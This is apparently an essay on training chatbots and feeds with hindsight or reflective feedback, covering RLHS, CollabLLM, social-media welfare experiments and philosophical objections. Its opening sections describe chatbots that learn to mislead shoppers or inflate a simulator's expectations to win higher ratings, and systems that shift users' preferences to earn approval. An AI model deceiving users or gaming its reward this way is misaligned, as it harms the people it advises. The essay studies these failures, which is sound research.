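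The study's "hindsight" was a fact about a product, revealed a few minutes after the purchase. Half the participants finished the whole study within five minutes. They gained information, but almost no time passed, and they had no experience of living with what they had bought. The fact was also in the shop's product list from the start, so a rater who could read the list would have caught the lie about 8K immediately, without simulating a purchase. To find out whether imagined consequences add anything to fact-checking, someone would have to compare hindsight raters with raters who judge straight away but can see the list.

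Participants who bought nothing learned nothing new before their second rating. Suppose a chatbot wrongly says that no set has 8K. The customer leaves, gets a utility of 0 and never finds out that a suitable set was available. She has no more reason to lower her rating than if the chatbot had been right. Hindsight ratings of this kind penalise bad purchases but not missed ones, so training on them may favour a chatbot that talks customers out of buying.

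Liang and colleagues give an example of a related failure. A customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The $950 and $770 machines both have them, and the list doesn't specify whether the $584 one does. A model trained with partial hindsight recommends the $950 machine as the only one that meets the requirement. The customer buys it, for a utility of 770/950, or 0.81. When she learns that the racks do adjust, she is satisfied, because she doesn't find out that the $770 machine has them too. The model no longer lies about the product it recommends, but it misleads her about the others. Oracle hindsight would expose this, but real customers seldom get a full account of the products they turned down.

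The published version of *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for advice on restaurants and online courses as well as shopping. Each kind of advice involves a list of features that someone can check. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), a later study of the same shopping data by some of the same researchers, varied only the information available to the chatbot: that a product had the desired feature, that it lacked it, or neither. It found that ordinary RLHF can make assistants more likely to make statements without regard for the truth. This strengthens the case against immediate feedback, but it isn't an independent test of hindsight feedback. There is no known replication on newer or much larger models.

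### When the simulator is wrong

Outside a shop, a language model would have to guess the outcomes. Liang and colleagues claim that their result still holds, even when the chatbot's own model does the guessing. They reason that a simulated outcome may be wrong, but if its errors don't depend on what the chatbot said, the chatbot can't improve the outcome by raising the customer's hopes.

A simulator can make many random mistakes and still be useful. In the television example, suppose the simulator wrongly reports with probability $s$ that the $1,021 set has 8K. Buying it then appears to be worth $2s - 1$ on average, while leaving the shop is worth 0, so the truthful answer still scores higher whenever $s$ is below one half. With $s = 0.3$, buying scores −0.4 instead of the correct −1, so the training signal is weaker but still favors the truthful answer.

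Even if the chatbot's answer has no effect on the simulator, a lie can still score higher than the truth, because answers lead to decisions and the simulator may overrate some decisions relative to others. Suppose training on positive product reviews has led it to predict that most purchases work out, so that $s = 0.6$. Buying then scores 0.2 and leaving scores 0, so the lie gets the higher score because it leads the customer to buy. An error would be harmless if it were the same for every decision, since only the gap between two scores matters, or if it were too small to reverse their order.

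A worse problem arises if the simulator reads the conversation. A language model given a conversation in which the chatbot promises 8K may describe a customer enjoying her 8K picture. Then $s$ might be 0.1 after an honest answer but 0.8 after a confident lie, and buying would appear to be worth 0.6. The chatbot can once again earn a better score by inflating expectations, this time the simulator's. Using the chatbot's own model as the simulator makes this more likely, because both may make the same factual errors.

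Liang and colleagues also tried a weaker simulator, replacing the 70B model with Llama-2-7B, the model they were training. With PPO, utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the large simulator and −0.71 for immediate feedback, so some loss of accuracy did little harm. But this test took place in the shop, where the system supplied the facts about what the customer had bought. It has no such facts about how a man's brother will react to an apology, so a chatbot's optimism could bias the simulation there.

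Developers can check a simulator against reality before relying on it. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) describes how to do this for simulated users. A program writes a description of a real person from one of her conversations, has several language models play her, and compares what they do with what she did. It then turns the differences into instructions for rewriting the description. Developers could check simulated outcomes the same way if some users reported what had happened to them.

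Training the simulator on more comparisons to correct it may make it less accurate. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) started with a language model that listed the possible outcomes of a push and gave each a probability. Its estimates of the hazard were off by only 2.4 percentage points on unfamiliar layouts. Further training on a truthful judge's comparisons moved between 33 and 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occur in the situation described. The model then overestimated the danger and held back safe pushes. The comparisons only show which of two outcomes is better, but training on them can wrongly change the model's estimates of which is likelier.

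### Rewards from simulated later turns

Simulation can also be limited to the conversation itself. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) score an answer by what happens over the next few simulated turns. They argue that ordinary training favours a complete-looking reply over a useful question because it rewards each reply separately.

Let $m$ be the chatbot's answer and $h$ the conversation before it. A language model then plays the user and continues the conversation several times. The reward for the answer is the average score of the resulting conversations:

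$$\text{MR}(m) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{future}}\big[R(h, m, \text{future})\big]$$

The score $R$ is the sum of three parts. The first measures success at the task, for example whether a program passes its tests or how closely a document resembles a reference version. The second subtracts up to one point for length, to limit how much the user has to read and type. The third is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of qualities such as how engaging the conversation was. The simulation looks ahead only a fixed number of turns to limit computation.

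In one case, a user wanted a program that splits a text file into words. One reply was a finished program that also, unasked, converted everything to lower case and removed common words. Another reply asked which kind of splitting the user needed. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the finished program. When Wu and colleagues looked two or three turns ahead, the question scored much higher, because it led to a program that worked.

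The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B this way, with GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user. Their best-performing version overall passed 13.0% of coding tasks, compared with 11.0% for the same model instructed to ask questions, and solved 16.5% of hard maths problems, compared with 12.5%. Judged interactivity in document editing rose much more, from 62 to 92 out of 100, but training had rewarded that quality directly. The fairest evidence that later turns matter comes from a separate comparison on document editing, where rewards that accounted for later turns generally did better than rewards for the immediate reply, even when both used the same components.

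Wu and colleagues also had 201 crowd workers each write a document with one of three assistants over at least eight turns. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the new model than with the original, and the work took 10.4% less time. About 57% of the new model's users gave their document a 9 or 10 out of 10, compared with 39% for the original. On a test with ambiguous and clear questions, the new model asked for clarification of 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16% for the original. But it answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%, which could be tiresome for users.

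This method extends the time frame from one reply to a whole conversation, which is still short. The workers rated their documents as soon as they finished, but someone who writes a personal statement may not learn for months how its readers responded. The simulated user also has a fixed goal from the start, and the score rewards reaching it. If an angry tenant asks for a fierce letter, the method can teach a chatbot to write the letter she wants in fewer turns. It can't teach the chatbot to find out that she will want a milder one by morning.

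*Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) considers much longer-term effects. It uses language models to project how advice might affect society, searches for undesirable results, and feeds these projections into retraining. It reports a substantial improvement in alignment. But each added step in a simulation can introduce another error, and such distant effects are the hardest to check.

### Waiting for real outcomes

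A developer who distrusts simulators can wait to see what happens. The earliest real evidence is often the user's next message. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a one-word answer, yes or no, and complains when the chatbot doesn't comply. The method shows the model this complaint, recalculates how likely it would have been to write each word of its original answer, and penalizes the words that become less likely. Users write such messages anyway, so the feedback costs almost nothing to collect. But it arrives within minutes, too early to catch mistakes such as bad advice on a lease, which a tenant can't complain about until something has gone wrong.

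For longer delays, developers tend to use a substitute signal. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) lists whether someone returns the next day among the signals a chatbot could learn from, but uses heart reactions to individual replies instead. A large service collects enough of these sparse reactions to train on, and they correlate with retention. Like answers to Meta's question about returning for more videos, they are an immediate signal used to predict later behaviour, and neither signal shows whether the advice worked.

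*FutureWorld* (2026) shows that a system can wait for the real outcome before assigning a reward. It asks an AI agent for the probability of a future event, then looks up the result on the scheduled date. This works because public sources record the result, the date is known in advance, and the forecast doesn't affect the event. None of these conditions holds for personal advice. Often only the user knows what happened, nobody knows when to ask her, and good advice is supposed to change the outcome.

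Advertisers have long dealt with purchases that come days after a click. *DMRL* (2026) describes two kinds of remedy. Some methods correct for false negatives, such as a customer recorded as a non-buyer who just hasn't bought yet. Others learn to predict long-term results from early behaviour. A chatbot developer could likewise ask a few thousand users, a month after a conversation, how things had gone, then train a model to predict their answers from what was visible at the time. Platforms extend a small survey to a whole feed in the same way. This approach would fail where the early signs are misleading, as they were for the shoppers who gave a rating of 3.74 to a chatbot that had deceived them.

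Outcomes and satisfaction also need separate records. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) estimated from a health-coaching chatbot's logs that, in two of four user groups, always using its tools would raise an objective score but lower satisfaction, compared with never using them. A developer who combined the two measures into one number would miss this conflict. These results are estimates and have not come from an experiment.

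The developer then has to decide which answer deserves the credit. If a tenant's heating is fixed after three weeks, she may have had twenty exchanges with the chatbot and taken advice from a neighbour in that time, and the landlord may have been about to call a plumber anyway. For software agents, *HINT-SD* (2026) uses a program to review a failed task and identify the steps at fault, such as a missing access code at step 14. This is feasible because the agent's steps are recorded and the error is easy to recognise, but the developer has no such record of what the tenant, her neighbour and the landlord did.

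*Prompt reinforcing for long-term planning of large language models* (2025) criticises feedback that reduces a whole conversation to a single verdict, and has a language model assess each turn instead. Each answer gets credit for the user's immediate reaction and for any change in the estimated final result. If an answer raises the tenant's estimated chance of a repair from 40% to 70%, it earns 0.3 for that change. But these estimates are made during the conversation, so they rely on foresight rather than hindsight, and a reassuring answer could raise them without making the repair more likely.

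Unlike a real conversation, a simulated one can be replayed from the same point with a different answer, so researchers can attribute the difference in outcome to that answer.

| | Delay | Main cost | What gets the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated outcome (Liang and colleagues) | None | About two days of computing for a set of comparisons | A conversation and the decision that followed |
| Simulated later turns (Wu and colleagues) | None | Several simulated conversations per answer | One answer |
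| User's next message | Seconds to minutes | Almost none | Single words |
| Reported real outcome | Days to months | Reminders and lost responses | Everything the user did in between |

Developers may be able to afford human raters, at least for simple cases. Liang and colleagues paid each participant $1.10. At that rate, having people hold and rate the 22,000 conversations behind 11,000 comparisons would cost about $24,000. Half-hour writing sessions, at the $10 that Wu and colleagues paid, would cost $220,000. Either budget would cover only simulated hindsight with human judges. Developers would still have to wait for real consequences, and exposing people to bad advice to record the damage would be unethical.

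Developers can avoid part of the credit problem by randomly assigning users to one of two versions of a chatbot and asking both groups a month later whether their problem had been solved. Outside help, such as from neighbours or plumbers, would then affect both groups about equally. If one version raised the share of solved problems from 50% to 55%, developers would need about 1,600 reports per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one user in 20 replied, they would have to ask 32,000 people per version, which a large company could easily do. The result would show which version to release, but not which of its answers had helped. It would be trustworthy only if the two versions' satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to reply.

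## Do reflective answers track users' long-run welfare?

The case for collecting reflective answers combines three claims: that people judge differently after reflecting, that their later judgments predict outcomes better than their immediate ones, and that a system acting on those later judgments makes people better off. The third claim doesn't follow from the first two. The woman with the video app may say that she wasted her hour, and this may correctly predict that she'll be tired again next Tuesday. But if the app responds by hiding the clips she likes, she might be just as tired and more bored.

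To test whether acting on reflective answers helps, researchers would randomly assign people to use either a system trained on those answers or one trained on immediate reactions. Weeks later, they would measure how people's lives were going, using data other than the training answers. The best experiments so far each do part of this.

### Articles people would ideally read

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) compared recommendations based on what people actually want to read with recommendations based on what they would ideally want to read. They first had 898 people rate how much they actually and ideally wanted to read each of 52 posts of news articles. They then trained models on these ratings to predict both ratings for ten of the articles from a person's reactions to the other 42.

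In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to the 42 posts, and a program recommended one of the remaining ten articles to each of them. The program randomly used the model of actual preferences, the model of ideal preferences, or neither. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models picked different articles. For example, the ideal model was more likely to pick personal finance tips, and the actual model was more likely to pick a paternity scandal. Participants said whether they would choose to read the recommended article, but then all had to read it. They answered on seven-point scales, except for the choice and the price.

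| | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

The ideal picks raised people's feeling of being better off by 0.37 standard deviations and lowered their enjoyment by 0.26, according to a rough calculation from the published test statistics. People evidently distinguish what they enjoy from what they think is good for them.

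It is harder to tell whether the articles did participants any good, because participants rated the benefit immediately after reading a single article. Someone who believes she ought to read about personal finance will probably say that she ideally wants to and that doing so made her better off, even if she never saves any money. The researchers also chose the ten articles partly because they produced large gaps between actual and ideal preferences, so the gap would probably be smaller in an ordinary feed.

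On a real platform, people could also skip the article. Suppose a rating of 1 means no benefit, so that the ideal picks gave readers 2.91 points of benefit and the actual picks 2.20. If only those who chose to read had benefited, and by the average amount, the benefit per recommendation would have been 0.40 × 2.91 = 1.16 for the ideal picks and 0.52 × 2.20 = 1.14 for the actual ones, so the ideal picks would have had almost no advantage. A platform that wants to use people's ideals to help them therefore has to find things they will also choose.

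In a longer experiment, described in Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, researchers randomly assigned 2,000 users of the social network Bluesky to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US election and surveyed them weekly. An engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with a chronological feed. The third feed gave less prominence to very frequent posters and toxic posts. After the election, its users reported enjoying Bluesky more than users of the engagement-based feed did.

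The Bluesky study is good evidence that a platform can reduce toxic content without becoming less enjoyable. It is weaker evidence about reflective answers, because the researchers rather than the users decided what to demote. Enjoying Bluesky is also only a small part of how someone's life is going.

### Leaving Facebook and limiting the phone

Economists have measured well-being more directly, by changing how much people use a platform instead of how it ranks posts. In "The Welfare Effects of Social Media", Allcott, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and Gentzkow (2020) asked Facebook users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. The median answer was about $100. The researchers then randomly chose some of the roughly 1,700 people who would accept about that amount or less, and paid them to deactivate.

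Deactivating Facebook freed about an hour a day, some of which people spent with friends and family or watching television alone. It raised an index of subjective well-being by 0.09 standard deviations but reduced people's knowledge of the news. Several weeks after the experiment, those who had deactivated still used the Facebook app about 22% less than the comparison group, and they valued access to it less.

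People who had tried four weeks without Facebook judged it less favourably than people who hadn't, which fits the rise in well-being. But participants knew whether they had left Facebook, and some may have reported the benefits they thought the researchers expected. The experiment also excluded the people who demanded the most money to leave, who may have had the most to lose. And someone may reasonably accept being a little less cheerful in return for knowing what is going on.

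Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in "Digital Addiction", came closer to acting on reflective preferences. They gave some of about 2,000 American smartphone users an app that let them set daily time limits. A limit is a judgment users make in advance, and the phone applies it when they are tempted. Over 12 weeks, the option reduced use of social media and web browsers by about 22 minutes a day, or 16%. The researchers paid another group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. That group kept using these apps less after the payments stopped, which suggests that much of the use was habit.

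From these results, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. Their economic model, like the two-selves model of a browsing session, treats the person's long-run plan as the correct standard. The figure therefore estimates how much less people would use social media if they followed their plans, and can't show that those plans are good for them.

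### Personal advice, two weeks later

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run by the UK AI Security Institute with 2,302 British adults. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, while a comparison group chatted about hobbies. About 95% returned for a follow-up two to three weeks later, and 75.6% of those who had received personal advice said they had followed it.

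The researchers combined ten questionnaires into a single well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than people who had discussed a hobby. At the follow-up, they scored 0.02 lower, with a plausible range from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. A developer who measured well-being only at the end of the conversation would have concluded that talking about hobbies was better for people, but the difference didn't last.

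Participants also rated in hindsight whether the advice had made them feel better. Those who said they had followed it rated it about one point higher, on a five-point scale, than those who hadn't. But the gap was just as large in the hobby group. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who report following advice may also tend to report feeling better, perhaps because they think the study expects it. If so, a developer who trained a chatbot on answers to this question could reward advice that people like to say they followed.

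The advice may still have been useful. Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so it can't show how participants would have fared without one. Better wording on a job application, for example, might matter a great deal without affecting anxiety or sleep within three weeks. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that talking to a chatbot raised momentary well-being more than journaling did, especially when the topic was negative, but left open whether the gain lasts.

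### Why well-being measures seldom move

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* reports that when platforms change their ranking, broad outcomes such as well-being typically move by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, which is usually too little to detect. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major ranking change meant to promote "meaningful social interactions". It found no difference in general well-being between people who had the change and a group from whom it had withheld the change for six months.

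To see what such a result can rule out, suppose researchers compare two equal groups and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level. If the effect is $d$ standard deviations, each group needs

$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

| Average effect (standard deviations) | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.09, as for four weeks off Facebook | 1,900 |
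| 0.05 | 6,300 |
| 0.02 | 39,000 |
| 0.01 | 157,000 |

If the 100,000 people in Facebook's survey were split evenly between two groups, the survey had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.018 standard deviations but only about a 35% chance of detecting one of 0.01. An average effect of 0.01 can still matter. It would arise if one user in 50 became worse off by half a standard deviation and nobody else changed, and on a service with two billion users, one in 50 is 40 million people.

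We should also expect small effects. In the 2018 experiment, leaving Facebook altogether raised well-being by only 0.09 standard deviations. In larger experiments before the 2020 election, Allcott and colleagues (2025) found that deactivation improved an index of emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.04 for Instagram users ("The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State"). If reordering a feed had a tenth of the effect that leaving Facebook had in 2018, researchers would need about 194,000 people in each group to detect it.

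So when an experiment detects no effect, that is good evidence against a large average change but weak evidence against a small one. An average can also hide opposite changes. Diet videos may be harmless to most people but dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. Participants at the 2024 workshop disagreed about how often ranking affects groups differently. The experiments also miss changes that reach everyone, such as when publishers change what they produce to suit a new ranking.

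Changes to a platform shift answers to narrow questions more easily than answers to broad ones. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, although general well-being didn't change detectably. Workshop participants recommended asking about a whole session as a compromise between asking about one post and asking about a person's life. A platform could use answers to narrower questions to show that it had reduced a particular bad experience, without having to show that its users were happier in general.

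### How looking back can mislead

Psychologists distinguish experienced utility (how good or bad each moment of an episode feels as it happens) from remembered utility (how good or bad the person later judges the episode to have been). The sum of the moments depends on how long the episode lasts, but people don't form their later judgments by adding up the moments.

In "When More Pain Is Preferred to Less", Kahneman, Fredrickson, Schreiber and Redelmeier (1993) had 32 people hold one hand in painfully cold 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they held the other hand in the same water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When they had to choose which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one.

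The peak-end rule explains this: people remember an experience as roughly the average of its most intense moment and its last one. Suppose the cold water causes 8 units of pain a second, and the slightly warmer water 6. The short trial totals 480 units of pain and the long one 660, but under the rule people remember the short trial as an 8 and the long one as a 7.

The same could happen to a survey about last night's videos. If a viewer enjoys each of four clips at 7 out of 10, her enjoyment totals 28 and the rule predicts she will remember the evening as a 7. Clips at 9, 3, 3 and 8 total only 23, but the rule predicts she will remember an 8.5. A platform that trained on next-morning ratings could raise them by saving a good clip for last, which would make them especially misleading as a measure of how the evening had felt. The woman's remark at breakfast is less open to this objection because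 it was about her tiredness and the unanswered message.

The Facebook deactivation experiment suggests a similar gap. The improvement in well-being appeared in the survey at the end of the four weeks. When text messages asked people how they were feeling during the experiment, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Text messages are a noisy measure, so the two results may not conflict, but a researcher who cares only about experienced utility should have less confidence in the benefit.

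Knowing how a decision turned out also affects how people judge it. "Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation" (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes a doctor who recommends a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Students thought better of the same decision when the patient lived than when he died, though the doctor couldn't have known which would happen.

This bias is less of a problem for a chatbot when many people receive the same advice. If asking for a raise works nine times in ten, one user in ten will unfairly blame the advice, but the average rating will still reflect how often it works. The average can miss rare disasters, however. If a piece of advice saves most people some trouble but ruins one in 1,000, there is an 82% chance that a sample of 200 raters will include nobody it ruined. Training on their hindsight ratings would then encourage the chatbot to give reckless advice, while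 a careful rater who estimated the risk in advance might have objected.

People may also shade their answers to look good, to themselves as well as to others. A viewer may call her hour wasted because she would like to be someone who reads in the evening, or call it worthwhile to avoid admitting that she wasted it. These motives bias answers in opposite directions, so a platform can't correct for them with a fixed adjustment. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) adds that people often know what they prefer without knowing why. It therefore suggests that platforms predict both behaviour and stated preferences, along with signs of people's psychological states, rather than replace behaviour with stated preferences.

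### When a system changes what people endorse

Even a user with an unbiased memory can't settle whether a system is good for her if it has changed the standards by which she judges it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and made users' political opinions more conservative. Some of them would presumably then have endorsed posts they would once have rejected.

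Chatbots can change preferences too. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,028 British adults who talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal activity to make some versions warmer and more personal and others colder and more formal. By the end, people who had used a warm version were 5.8 points more inclined, on a 100-point scale, to seek AI companionship in future. A single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. In *Tailored to you*, a five-day trial by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), seeking advice from an AI also affected how willing people said they were to ask other people for advice.

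A system that maximises reflective approval can score higher by causing such changes. Suppose a user likes gardening clips and would approve of her feed on 70% of mornings. The app could instead spend a month drawing her into political quarrels. She approves on only 40% of mornings during that month but on 90% afterwards, because she has come to think that the quarrels matter. Her approval over the year averages 86%, so an app maximising her approval would show her the quarrels. Asking her later, or asking her to think harder, wouldn't reveal a problem, because she sincerely endorses her new preferences.

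Ashton and Franklin discuss several technical remedies. One serves the user according to the preferences she would have had if she had never met the system. Another penalises the system for unnatural changes to her preferences, where natural changes are those that random recommendations would cause. They object that such methods can't separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones. Someone may be delighted that an app taught her to love opera, even though she would never have discovered it from random recommendations.

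Ashton and Franklin propose learning people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. People have them when they feel guilty about a pleasure, or when they dislike exercise but wish they liked it. One of the researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so he might welcome a recommender that gradually changed his taste. People also care how a change comes about, and may accept learning from experience but not manipulation. Ashton and Franklin suggest asking for consent before a recommendation that would change someone, much as film classifications warn viewers before a film begins.

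The proposal depends on meta-preferences being harder to change than ordinary ones, and Ashton and Franklin argue that they are. For example, a nearby burger restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch but not her wish to be healthy. But they acknowledge that a recommender could aim to change the meta-preferences themselves. Appealing to a preference about meta-preferences wouldn't solve the problem, since the system might change that too.

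Meta-preferences are still useful if the platform collects them before it has had much influence on the user. The gardener could say in her first week whether she would be happy to become more interested in politics, and the platform could remind her of her answer a year later, though by then she might have good reason to reject it. The platform could also compare her with users randomly assigned a different feed, much as a developer could compare raters who had talked to different chatbots. If the two groups came to endorse different things, the platform could not tell from either group's approval which was better off.

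### Should reflection overrule impulse?

Platforms that rank by reflective answers rely on an argument that they seldom spell out:

1. People sometimes want something on impulse that they reject on reflection, and a feed has to favour one or the other.
2. When people reflect, they use more of the relevant facts and depend less on passing moods.
3. A judgment made in this way is more likely to identify what is good for the person.
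4. The judgment is the person's own, and not one that the platform has imposed on her.
5. So, unless there is evidence that her judgment is mistaken, the feed should follow it rather than her impulse.

The possibility that a system shapes what people endorse puts the fourth step in doubt. Philosophers have questioned the others.

In "On Acting Rationally against One's Best Judgment" (2000), Nomy Arpaly argues that people can overlook some of what they know when they reflect. She imagines Emily, who has always believed that she should take a doctorate in chemistry. Once she begins, Emily feels restless and sad. The research doesn't suit her talents, and the people who thrive there are unlike her. She notices these things but ignores them when she deliberates. One day she leaves on a whim, calls herself lazy and irrational, and feels relieved. Arpaly argues that leaving is more rational than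 following her considered judgment would have been, because Emily's feelings respond to reasons that her deliberation leaves out.

A viewer like Emily might say every Sunday that she wants economics lectures, then skip them every Monday because they are badly made and she already knows the material. An app that enforced her Sunday judgment would ignore the better evidence, which is her skipping. The best reply on behalf of reflection is that Emily's deliberation was incomplete. If someone had asked Emily why she felt so miserable, she might have concluded that she should leave. That reply works in principle, but it means that a platform should treat repeated skipping as a reason to ask the viewer again, and not just as weakness to overcome.

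Other critics address informed-desire accounts, which define a person's good by what she would want if fully informed. David Sobel, in "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994), doubts that anyone could have all the information needed to compare the lives open to her. To appreciate a life fully, she would need to know what it is like to live it, and someone who has lived in a modern city can't know what it is like to be an Amish person who has known nothing else. If a person samples the lives one after another, each affects how she experiences the next, but if she forgets each before starting another, she has trouble comparing them. This is a serious difficulty for choices between whole ways of life, but it matters much less for a choice between an hour of clips and an hour of sleep, because most people have had plenty of both.

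Connie Rosati, in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995), asks why a person should defer to her fully informed self. Absorbing so much information might change her character so much that the adviser would be more like a stranger. In "Internalism and the Good for a Person" (1996), Rosati suggests limiting this problem by requiring that the actual person, thinking under ordinary good conditions, care about what her improved self would want. The woman with the video app would probably accept advice from a version of herself who had slept well, but she might not accept it from one who had lost all interest in jokes.

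David Velleman raises a different problem in "Brandt's Definition of 'Good'" (1988). The same facts can be presented in many ways, and people's desires depend on the presentation. An app could tell the woman that she spent 60 minutes watching videos, or it could show her the six clips that made her laugh. Both would be accurate, but she might regret the evening after only one of them. Platforms can partly address this with the test for non-attitudes, by asking the same question in several ways and trusting only the judgments that stay the same.

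These three objections are strongest against the theory that a person's good *consists in* what she would want under ideal conditions. The platform's argument depends only on the weaker claim that her judgment under better conditions is better evidence of what is good for her. Similarly, a doctor can take a patient's rested description of her pain more seriously than a confused one at three in the morning without having a theory of ideal descriptions. But if reflective judgment is only evidence, other evidence can outweigh it.

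The last step is open to the charge of paternalism. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in "Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent", object to economists who correct people's choices as if psychological error had distorted the true preferences of a perfectly rational agent inside each person. They see no good reason to believe that such an agent exists. On this view, the woman is as much herself when she watches clips on Monday as when she disapproves on Tuesday, and a platform has no business favoring her later judgment.

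The best reply to the charge of paternalism is that a feed has no neutral setting. Ranking by clicks, for example, favors users' momentary preferences over their reflective ones. Khambatta and colleagues propose that platforms let people choose how often they see particular kinds of content, which respects users' judgment without requiring the platform to say what is good for them. But most platforms at the 2024 workshop reported that no more than a few percent of users touch such ranking controls. Everyone else gets the default, so the charge of paternalism applies to whichever default the platform's staff choose.

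### Can retention stand in for welfare?

Platforms would avoid many of these difficulties if they could judge welfare by whether people come back. Returning takes time or effort, so people have less reason to flatter themselves than when they answer a survey. Someone who returns has usually also lived with some of the consequences of earlier visits. In the experiment on ideal preferences, participants were slightly more willing to reuse the service they thought had made them better off.

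However, leaving a social network may mean losing touch with friends who stay, whereas a restaurant customer can easily go elsewhere. "When Product Markets Become Collective Traps" (Bursztyn, Handel, Jiménez and Roth, 2023) found that, on average, college students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks if their fellow students stayed on it, but would have paid $28 for everyone, themselves included, to give it up. Those students preferred staying to leaving alone but would rather everyone left, and TikTok's retention figures would record only that they stayed.

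Habit can also keep people coming back. The digital-addiction experiment suggests that much phone use is habit. If so, how much people use their apps depends partly on how much they used them before, which makes use a poor measure of how much the apps benefit them.

In the first session of the four-week chatbot trial, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, out of 100. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But people grew more attached over the month, becoming sadder about their conversations ending, and this sadness rose faster with the warmer versions. Yet the warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional health compared with the cold ones (0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05).

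Kirk and colleagues also classified participants by how their liking and sadness at parting changed. For 23%, liking fell while sadness rose, which the researchers regard as a sign of dependency. With only four groups, many people would land in that one by chance, so the difference between versions is more informative. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. The researchers paid people to take part in the daily sessions, so the trial didn't measure retention. It does suggest that a chatbot could make people want to return without doing them any good.

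Asking people about helpfulness might have exposed this sooner. They never rated the warm versions as more helpful than the cold ones, even at the start, when they found the warm versions much more engaging. A developer who collected immediate helpfulness ratings would have had no reason to prefer the warm versions, while one who tracked attachment would have had one.

Longer use may do harm, although the evidence is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with artificial characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, and less contact with other people appeared to account for the link. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to use the service, and nearly two-thirds of the participants dropped out. People whose lives were already getting worse may have withdrawn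 from others and kept talking to the chatbot.

Retention can also fall because a product has worked. A tenant may stop using a chatbot once it has helped her get her heating fixed, and someone who finds a partner deletes the dating app. A chatbot that solved problems completely could get fewer return visits than one that solved them halfway. Meta's survey question about returning for similar videos has the same limitation.

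Retention is better evidence of welfare when people can leave easily, know the consequences of staying and have had a chance to lose the habit. A platform could create some of these conditions by offering to pay randomly chosen users to take a break, and then measure how many come back. After the four-week break in the Facebook experiment, people still used Facebook close to four-fifths as much. Some of that use was probably worthwhile, and some may have continued only because their friends were still there.
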